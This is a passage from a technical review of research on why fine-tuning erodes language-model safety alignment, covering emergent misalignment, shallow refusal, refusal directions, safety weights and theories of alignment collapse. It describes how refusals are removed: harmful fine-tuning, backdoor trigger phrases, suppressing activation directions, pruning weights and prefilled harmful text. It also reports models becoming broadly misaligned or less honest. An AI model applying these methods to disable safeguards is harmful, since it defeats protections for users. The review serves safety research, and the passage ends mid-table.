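When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. Ordinary data seems much less likely to cause broad misalignment than to weaken a model's refusals, but it sometimes does. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real Stack Exchange answers to chemistry questions, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

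### Is it just overtraining?

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on secure and on insecure code, using two random seeds for nearly all of them. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code one.

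Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds, and three more models did so with one. Larger models tended to be more affected (r = 0.67), but this correlation depends heavily on the few models with more than 200 billion weights.

The researchers also saved each model about every five steps during a run of about 40 steps. They looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code version was not significantly worse. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had by then learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of it by step 8. Stopping early would therefore have preserved most of the intended learning, and at least 90% of it in five of the seven runs. OpenAI's service did not provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed about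 three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

These results make early stopping a useful precaution, but it only works if someone tests the model's alignment during training. A company that doesn't know its data is flawed may not think to test it. The right step to stop at also varied between runs of the same model, from 12 to 24 for Qwen3-235B. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so some of the "safe" checkpoints could already have been slightly misaligned.

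The argument is much weaker for bad advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after 39% of the training. Stopping before that happened never preserved 90% of the task performance. Zhang and colleagues tried another way to separate misalignment from task learning, by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules. On their larger question sets, runs that had learned the data equally well differed in alignment by no more than about 4 points out of 100. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the model fitted the training data better.

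The low replication rate is also partly a matter of what researchers measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 flawed datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. They measured the change in each behaviour as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became bad. Averaged over the behaviours and datasets, the change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points of general ability, and the LoRA training reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture.

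The models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but their rate of discriminatory answers rose (Δ = 0.18). Gemma-4-31B looked robust, with an overall figure of 0.079, but its figure for deception was 0.425. A model that passes the usual test of emergent misalignment may still have become less honest. These figures come from a single seed per model and dataset, so they are stronger evidence that the damage takes different forms than they are evidence that one model is safer than another.

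### Repair, and how to settle the question

Emergent misalignment often takes little training to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which brought its score on the main misalignment test almost back to zero. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, and Askin and colleagues found that aligned data from almost any combination of task and topic was enough to reverse the misalignment. These results suggest that the original fine-tuning had not erased the model's better dispositions, although models that look repaired can still misbehave in response to particular cues.

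The data may explain some of the apparent ease of repair, however. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately misaligned and realigned a Qwen model by fine-tuning it on risky and safe financial advice. The model recovered within about 40 examples and then seemed to resist being misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again.

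So far, overtraining reasonably explains the effect of insecure code on some large models, but not the effect of bad advice. For code, researchers could test this explanation on checkpoints that have learned the task and still pass the alignment test. If the disposition is fragile, the toxic persona feature should already be more active in those checkpoints, and prompts that resemble the training data should already produce bad behaviour. If the problem is overtraining, neither should happen until later in training.

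The limited evidence so far is mixed. Wang and colleagues saw the feature rise when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their early-stopped models with adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code version, but Qwen3-235B did about as badly as it did without early stopping.

Many of Schreiber and Goldstein's test questions concern harm to people, which is close to what a model learns directly from reckless medical advice. Their models trained on that advice may therefore have seemed to become broadly misaligned sooner than they did. The first step would be to repeat the checkpoint analysis without those questions, which would show whether early stopping fails for bad advice in general or only appeared to fail because the test overlapped with the training.

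## Where refusal is stored in the network

Training on ten examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals or, with different examples, to restore them. One explanation is that refusal is stored in a small part of the model that further training easily changes. Researchers have looked for such a part in the opening words of a model's answers, in its activations and in its weights.

### The first few tokens

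Aligned models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". (Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 study of fine-tuning attacks.)

These openings prevented most harmful answers even in a model without alignment training. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining data contains enough refusals for a model to learn how they continue. Alignment training could therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings more likely, without changing much else.

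To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers compared aligned models with their base models at each position in a harmful answer. At every position, a model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two such sets of probabilities differ:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln[P(v) / Q(v)]

Here P(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the two models assign the same probability to every token, the divergence is zero.

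Suppose there are only two tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. At the start of an answer, the aligned model gives the refusing token a probability of 98%, and the base model gives it 20%. The divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.80), or about 1.48. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model gives the refusing token 10% and the base model gives it 5%, so the divergence is about 0.02. In this example, alignment training has greatly changed how the model starts an answer but has barely changed how it continues a harmful one.

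The real Llama-2 and Gemma models showed the same pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when its answer already contained five tokens of harmful text, and in 57.0% when it contained 40.

Ordinary alignment training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. Human-written example refusals refuse from the start, so they don't show a model how to stop after it has begun to comply. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has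 begun, the base model can already predict the rest fairly well, and confidently predicted tokens produce only small gradients. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the opening. The proof assumes near-certain predictions, but the measured probabilities were closer to 0.5, so it describes a tendency rather than a strict rule.

Harmful fine-tuning also acts mainly on the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest for those tokens, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps.

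### Remedies for shallow alignment

If refusal is fragile because it is shallow, training a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases, the training answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. When the model was later given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 4.5% of cases, compared with 57.0% before this training. The quality of its ordinary answers hardly fell.

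Their other remedy changes the later fine-tuning and leaves the released model as it is. It reduces the influence of a training token once the model's probability for that token has risen well above the aligned model's. Each token's gradient has the weight

w = 2σ(βΔ), where Δ = ln p(aligned) − ln p(current)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, w falls to 0.02 for the second to fifth tokens, where β is 2, but only to 0.89 for later tokens, where β is 0.1. The model can therefore learn new content but can't easily learn to open its answers differently.

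The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully after further training.

| Further training on | Ordinary model | Model with deeper alignment | Ordinary model, constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 identity-shifting examples | 79.5 | 53.9 | 8.1 |
| Harmful examples with a secret trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
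| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Deeper alignment protected the model well against benign fine-tuning but much less against deliberate attacks. The constraint worked against both, and an ablation supports the idea that the opening tokens are what matters. With the weak setting at every position, harmful examples still raised the rate to 86.2%. With the strict setting at every position, the rate stayed at 0.5%, but a model trained on school mathematics then solved only 2.1% of the problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The chosen mixture solved 37.4%, a modest loss in accuracy.

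The constraint is useful mainly to companies that sell fine-tuning, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without it. Deeper alignment is the only one of the two remedies that remains in an open-weight model, but after an attack with 100 examples, the model answered more than half of the harmful requests.

Researchers have since tried to extend alignment further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on preferences in stages, which suppressed harmful text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. But depth may not be enough, because Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage can turn an answer harmful even after a long refusal. They propose training models to recover at any point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before committing to a decision. The difference between the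 aligned and unaligned models then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in a stock opening phrase.

### A direction in the activations

The first word of a response depends on computation the model has already done. One can picture the activations at any point in that computation as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that harmful and harmless requests tend to lead to different positions, and that a single direction in this space largely controls whether the model refuses.

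Researchers found such a refusal direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Suppressing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, so the direction is a cause of refusal and not just a sign of it. With the direction strengthened, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

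Refusal directions don't seem to be limited to transformers, the design used by nearly all current language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Falcon-Mamba, which works without attention, and found that rotating a transformer's activation space was enough to transfer its refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba, where it still controlled refusal.

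More than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several that influence refusal while barely affecting one another, although those found later had weaker effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, but the style of refusal differed. Suppressing the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated those refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

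A single direction can also combine contributions from many parts of the network. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) traced which attention heads contribute specifically to the refusal signal. The ten most important accounted for 45% of the heads' contribution, and it took 67 to reach 80%. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, contributed 38% of the whole signal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that MLPs push towards refusal whether or not a request is harmful, and that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests comes mostly from attention. The refusal direction seems to be where many contributions add up, more than where the model works out whether to refuse.

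### A few per cent of the weights

Fine-tuning changes weights, so if refusal depended on only a small set of them, that would most directly explain why so little training does so much damage. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such a set in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing and for ordinary tasks, then selected those that mattered for refusing but not much for ordinary tasks. The paper calls these "safety-critical neurons", although they are individual weights.

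Fewer than 3% of the weights fell into this group. After they were removed, the 7-billion-weight model failed to refuse over 90% of harmful requests, up from zero, while its average score on six multiple-choice tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. The researchers also split the weight matrices into simpler components, called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of these were critical. In one case, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests and still scored 58% on the tests.

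These results are slightly less clear-cut than they sound. Random guessing would score roughly 37% on the six tests, so a fall from 58% to 50% is a substantial loss. The researchers also counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer was useless. When they removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, without sparing those that ordinary tasks also need, the average score dropped to about 35%, so a model evidently uses many of the same weights to refuse a request as to understand it.

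A more serious problem is that freezing the weights that supposedly contain refusal doesn't reliably preserve it during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze weights in order of their importance for safety, then trained the model on harmless Alpaca examples. With 10 examples, freezing 67% of all the weights reduced the failure rate from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it reduced the rate only from 94% to 89%. Training the remaining weights was enough to bypass the original mechanism.

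Searches for safety weights also find different weights when they use different sets of harmful requests. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested four published search methods, running each on ten sets of requests. For each method, the researchers divided the number of weights (or larger units) found in all ten results by the number found in at least one. A stable safety region would give a value near 1. Most values fell between 0.28 and 0.72, and they dropped much further when the researchers excluded the parts that ordinary tasks also use. The researchers could not reproduce the fourth method's results, which were for whole layers.

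An overlap of 0.28 is still far more than chance, because ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have practically none in common. So the searches find something real, but their results depend too much on the chosen requests to show reliably where refusal is stored. Researchers also disagree about which type of component contains the safety neurons. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites some studies that place them mainly in the MLPs and others that place them mainly in attention, though both groups report that these neurons make up less than 1% of the model.

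### The dispute over safety subspaces

Even if refusal has no weights of its own, it might still have its own directions of weight change. Fine-tuning shifts billions of weights at once, and the combined shift is a direction in the space of possible weight changes. If all the shifts that affect safety lay in a small part of that space, a "safety subspace", a provider could delete that part of a customer's update and keep the rest.

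Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the largest components of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. This preserved more of the harmful behaviour than keeping the part inside a random subspace of the same size, as one would expect of a safety subspace, but it also preserved more of the mathematical ability.

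The filter failed for the same reason. After training on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, removing the part of the update inside the subspace reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. But the test may have had little power for some models. Even training on harmful examples alone raised the smallest Qwen model's average harmfulness only from 1.55 to 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little harm to filter out.

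Their comparison of whole updates is stronger evidence. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on refusal, so if safety had its own subspace, both should mostly change the model within that subspace. Instead, the harmful updates overlapped most with the updates from mathematics training. In models trained only for safety, the safety updates also overlapped more with the mathematics updates than with the harmful ones.

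Activations gave a similar result. Those from two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more alike than those from harmful and mathematical prompts. This is compatible with the existence of a refusal direction, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions in which activations vary most, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose a direction for its effect on refusal. One direction among thousands can control a behaviour and still account for very little of the variation.

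*Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that different refusal examples push a model's weights in nearly the same few directions, so the gradient from one well-chosen example can stand in for a whole batch. This helps explain why repair needs so few examples. The finding seems to support the opposing view, but it doesn't show that those directions serve only refusal. A filter would need directions that do, and Ponkshe and colleagues looked for them without success.

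### Safety routing

If so little of the network is used only for refusal, fine-tuning may mostly break the connection between recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it. These seem to be separate steps. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal recognition of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, even though the model keeps writing.

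In September 2026, Guo and colleagues proposed that benign fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts "safety routing", the late computation that turns this recognition into a refusal. They examined a Llama model before and after training on 100 harmless examples, translating its activations at each layer into the words they made most likely. After the training, the signal for refusing still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and ended up higher, so the model complied.

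The researchers trace the damage to the final layers. After the benign fine-tuning, refusal was 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the final layer's MLP output weights, while the figure for science questions in a comparison model was only 1.2. Copying the aligned model's activations after the last layer into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the figure. The activations after the last layer almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore the refusal wherever the fault was. The same caution applies to a result they take as a sign that one damaged model's knowledge of safety had survived. Starting its answer with a refusal phrase reduced harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%, but this method also worked on Qi and colleagues' base models, which had never had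 alignment training. The surviving refusal signal is better evidence, and the quick repair is consistent with it.

### Depending on a part without being contained in it

Refusal seems to depend on the first few tokens of a response, a direction in the activations and a small share of the weights, without being contained in them. Interfering with any of these can stop a model from refusing, much as removing a fuse can turn off a house's lights. The understanding that refusal requires is spread through parts of the network that also do other work.

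This explains why removing a few per cent of the weights disables refusal, but freezing far more doesn't protect it. The existing mechanism depends on the removed weights, while fine-tuning can change the final choice of words through any weights left free. Qi and colleagues' constraint avoids this problem by limiting how the model's answers may begin, whichever weights produce them.

The evidence for this account is strongest for refusal in models with at most 13 billion weights, since only Arditi and colleagues tested much larger ones. It may not carry over to honesty or goodwill. A model can choose to refuse in its first few words, but a lie can come anywhere in an answer, so honesty would have to depend on more than how the answer begins.

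## Why small updates undo alignment before capability

Refusal relies on parts of the network that also do other work, so it isn't obvious why harmless training should damage refusal before anything else. Guo and colleagues found that their models lost most of their refusals after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and they ran the same test on other skills. They fine-tuned copies of the Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about science or news articles, then trained those copies on 100 Alpaca examples. Science accuracy fell by only 13.5 percentage points for Llama and 4.7 for Qwen, and scores on the news questions fell by 6.4 and 1.5 points.

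Alignment may weaken partly because harmless data gives a model no practice in refusing. Three theories go further, tracing the fragility of alignment to the small amount of data used to train it, the similarity of a model's refusals to one another, or the way the training path curves.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines "elasticity" as the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretraining behaviour when trained further. The paper derives elasticity from a link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, using −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/16 takes four. Training minimises this number of bits, so a model that fits a dataset well also compresses it well.

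The theory treats training as the joint compression of three datasets: a large pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂ and a still smaller set D₃ of later fine-tuning data. The model learns an average of the three, weighted by size:

p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of a given response in each dataset, and |D₁| is the size of D₁. The main theorem describes what happens to the model's fit as D₃ grows:

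rate of change for D₂ ≈ k × rate of change for D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

Suppose the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, and further training raises the loss on pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token. According to the theorem, the same training raises the loss on the alignment data by about 0.1 bits per token. For a 20-token refusal, that adds up to 2 bits, making the refusal a quarter as likely as before. A 20-token passage of ordinary text becomes only about 0.1% less likely, a change too small to notice. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the softer spring further.

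Their experiments test for two effects, called resistance and rebound. Resistance means that it is harder to move a pretrained model towards alignment than to move it back. To test for it, the researchers trained three Llama models on each of three datasets, saved a copy after each third of the data, and had every copy answer new questions. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (the forward step) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (the backward step). The training loss was lower for the backward step in all 27 comparisons, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama-2-13B on safety data. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

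Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster under later training. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started with better safety scores, but their scores fell faster under the unsafe training and ended lower. The decline then levelled off. Experiments with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The fall alone is weak evidence that pretraining pulls a model back, because unsafe training would make the model less safe anyway. The lower final scores of the models with the most safe training are stronger evidence.

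Rebound also grew with model size and pretraining data. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost alignment faster at first and more slowly later. So did versions of the small model TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. These experiments don't test the theorem directly, because they measured only the loss of alignment, while the theorem compares that loss with the loss of fit to pretraining data. The effect of pretraining seems to support the theorem, since more pretraining raises k, but more safe training lowers k, yet it too made the loss of alignment steeper.

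### What the theorem assumes

Developers train on D₁, D₂ and D₃ in sequence, but the theorem assumes that the model learns them together. Suppose that 5% of the responses to some request are refusals in the pretraining data and 100% are in the alignment data. With k = 1,000, a model that learned the weighted average would refuse about 5.1% of the time, so it would hardly be aligned even before further fine-tuning. Actual aligned models nearly always refuse, because alignment training came last and had an influence far beyond its share of the data. The theorem leaves out the advantage of being trained last, which later fine-tuning has over alignment.

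The theorem also assumes that the three datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow an idealised Pareto distribution. Harmful fine-tuning data is not independent of alignment data, because it often contains the same kinds of request with the opposite answers.

The "≈" also leaves out a constant. In the paper's proof, the ratio is k/α² rather than k, where α describes how evenly the data spreads its probability over possible responses. The proof assumes that α is large. With k = 1,000 and α = 10, alignment would lose fit 10 times as fast as pretraining, not 1,000 times.

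A more serious problem is that the theorem has the fit to both datasets changing in the same direction, when the changes should be opposite. Before D₃ is added, the model in this theory already fits D₁ and D₂ together as well as it can. A tiny perturbation therefore leaves their combined fit almost unchanged, just as a small step from the top of a hill hardly changes one's height. If the fit to one dataset gets worse, the fit to the other has to improve. The theorem misses this because its proof drops a term as large as the result it keeps. Restoring the term makes the ratio exactly k, with no α², but gives the two changes opposite signs. With independent data, the fit to the alignment set improves.

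The mathematics shows that a perturbation changes the fit to the smaller dataset much more than the fit to the larger one, but it doesn't show that the fit to the smaller dataset gets worse. That must depend on what the later data contains and on the order of training, so the case for elasticity rests on the experiments.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned Llama and Qwen models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, choosing either those that produced the largest gradients or those that produced medium ones. The large-gradient examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, such as classification, which clash with an aligned model's wordier style. Training on the large-gradient examples raised Qwen's harmful compliance from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on the medium-gradient examples raised it only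 to 5.8%. The results for Llama were similar.

The large-gradient examples also left both models closer to their pretrained versions than the middling ones did. For Qwen, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 after training on the large-gradient examples and 0.18 after training on the middling ones. For Llama, it was 0.51 and 0.68. We would expect this from elasticity, but the return was only partial. Even after the more damaging training, Llama was much closer to its aligned version, at 0.14, than to its pretrained one. The large gradients had only a slight tendency to point back towards the pretrained weights in the last layer, and the researchers found no such tendency in the middle layers.

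### Rebound and driving forces

Elasticity compares amounts of data, while *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) calculates how a single step of fine-tuning changes a model's current answers. The paper defines the alignment score S as the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. A model that refuses nine out of ten harmful requests has a refusal score of 0.9.

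The simplest version of their theory covers answers of one token. A model gives every possible token a raw score, then converts these scores into probabilities. A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the raw scores of tokens in the training data. It also lowers the raw score of every token in proportion to its current probability, so the tokens that the model already favours are pushed down hardest. The change in the alignment score is

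ΔS = η a(1 − a)(D + R)

D = Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)pᵢ

R = −aΣuᵢ² + (1 − a)Σvᵢ²

Here η is the step size and a is the current probability of an aligned answer. uᵢ and vᵢ describe how the model divides its aligned and misaligned answers, respectively, among tokens, and pᵢ are the token frequencies in the training data. The driving force D is positive if the training data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its misaligned ones. The rebound force R depends only on the model's current answers.

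The sums of squares measure how concentrated the answers are. Take a model that gives an aligned answer with probability 0.9 and spreads its misaligned answers evenly over four tokens, so that Σvᵢ² is 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25. If all its aligned answers use a single token, Σuᵢ² is 1 and

R = −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875

If its aligned answers are spread evenly over four tokens as well, Σuᵢ² is 0.25 and

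R = −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.2

With a step size of 0.1 and training data that favours neither kind of answer, one step lowers the alignment score by about 0.8 percentage points in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A model that has learned one stock refusal puts nearly all its probability on that refusal, where the downward push is strongest.

The formula also fits an earlier result from Fraser and colleagues, who found that a model trained on its own answers lost much less of its safety than one trained on somebody else's. In the formula, when the training data matches the model's own answers, the two forces cancel exactly and the score does not change.

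A very well aligned model should fall slowly at first and then faster as its refusals weaken, so the most aligned model may not fall fastest. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.09 for a model with a score of 0.9 but only about 0.01 for one with a score of 0.99. For the model with a single stock refusal, the step from 0.99 is roughly an eighth as large as the step from 0.9.

For longer answers, the theory adds up these effects over every token and gives early tokens the most weight, consistent with the finding that alignment is shallow. It also replaces the simple formula with one that includes a "kernel", which measures how much training on one text changes the model's predictions for another. The theory assumes that the relative sizes of these influences stay fairly constant, which is plausible only for short fine-tuning runs.

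To test the role of concentration, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of refusals to the same harmful requests:

- one fixed sentence for every request
- one of ten stock sentences
- individual refusals written by another model, Qwen3-8B
- those individual refusals rewritten in ten styles, from poetic to technical

They then trained the models on either harmful answers or harmless Alpaca examples. At equal levels of safety, models that had learned from less varied refusals became unsafe faster in both cases. The Alpaca result is more informative because harmless data should have little driving force against refusal, so most of the loss of safety should come from the rebound force.

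The experiment has some weaknesses. Huang and colleagues tested the models on the same harmful requests they had used in training, so the results don't show whether variety protects refusals of new requests. Variety alone may not explain the results either, since individually written refusals are probably also longer than stock sentences and respond to the particular request. All the models were briefly trained on the same Alpaca collection before learning to refuse, so the later Alpaca training may have been less neutral than intended. Huang and colleagues describe their results only as consistent with the theory, because measuring the forces directly in a large model is impractical.

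### Curvature

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the puzzle of why harmless fine-tuning often affects refusal. Suppose that refusal is sensitive to changes in only 100 directions in a model with a billion weights. A random update of the weights would have about one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so if harmless fine-tuning changed the weights at random, it would almost never affect refusal.

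One answer would be that fine-tuning points towards the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues argue that damage occurs even when it doesn't, because the path of training bends. A model with just two weights, x and y, is enough to show how. Let refusal depend only on y, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −x − cxy

Both weights start at zero. The slope of the loss with respect to y is −cx, which is zero at first, so the first small step changes only x and does not affect refusal. Once x has grown, that slope is no longer zero, and training begins to change y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the damage to refusal is ½λy², where λ measures how sensitive refusal is to y, then the damage grows approximately as λc²t⁴/8.

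The general result has the same form. Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least in proportion to

λγ²t⁴

under three conditions. Alignment must be sensitive to only a few directions, the first update must almost avoid them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path towards them with some strength γ. Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by 16. If the first update had pointed into the sensitive directions, the damage would grow with t², and doubling the time would multiply it by 4.

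Fourth-power growth starts more slowly than quadratic growth, then becomes much steeper. This could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse. It could also explain why deleting the sensitive part of the first update protects only temporarily, since later updates gradually reintroduce it.

The paper's description of the damage as "structurally inevitable" is too strong, because the proof is conditional. It shows that a path will drift if the loss bends it in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning losses do this. The proof also assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned, and the growth law applies only near the start of training.

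The condition about sensitivity has the strongest experimental support. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to changes in each direction of its weights. For safe answers, a few directions accounted for much of the sensitivity. Other abilities might also depend on few directions, so this alone doesn't explain why alignment is lost first. Guo and colleagues compared refusals with science questions in a Llama model. The most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. By another measure the gap was smaller, with about 8 important directions for refusals and 11 for science.

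Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much the resulting weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, bad medical and financial advice produced large overlaps and harmful models, while conversation summaries and school mathematics produced smaller overlaps. With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly track harmfulness. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on summaries or mathematics did no measurable damage. Its harmfulness was 1.11 before and 1.10 after, on a scale from 1 to 5. The overlap describes where an update ended up, so these experiments don't show that it began outside the sensitive directions or that the damage grew with t⁴. The researchers did not measure γ because it takes too much computation.

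Curvature measurements are also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made refusal about a hundred times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers, which seems to contradict the idea that alignment occupies a sharply curved region. Sensitivity rose again in the last layer after harmless fine-tuning. But both groups estimate sensitivity from gradients on safe answers, and these gradients shrink as a model becomes more certain of those answers. Successful safety training would therefore make the region look flatter, and a loss of refusal would make it look sharper, even if curvature caused neither the gain nor the loss of refusal.

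Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues repeated the harmless fine-tuning with a method that steers training towards flatter regions. After 100 examples, Qwen's compliance with harmful requests was 63.6% with ordinary full fine-tuning and 32.7% with this method, while Llama's was 75.4% and 63.3%. After 5,000 examples the benefit had practically disappeared, so sharp curvature may contribute to early damage without explaining what happens in longer runs.

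### Similarity between alignment data and later data

None of these theories explains in plain terms which harmless datasets are the most dangerous. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suggest that a dataset does more damage if it resembles the data used for alignment. They trained Llama-2 base models on general instructions plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned the models on further tasks. For each task, they had chosen safety examples that were most similar to it, least similar to it, or random, judging similarity by the activations the texts produced in a model.

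The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning, for models aligned with 5,000 safety examples.

| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
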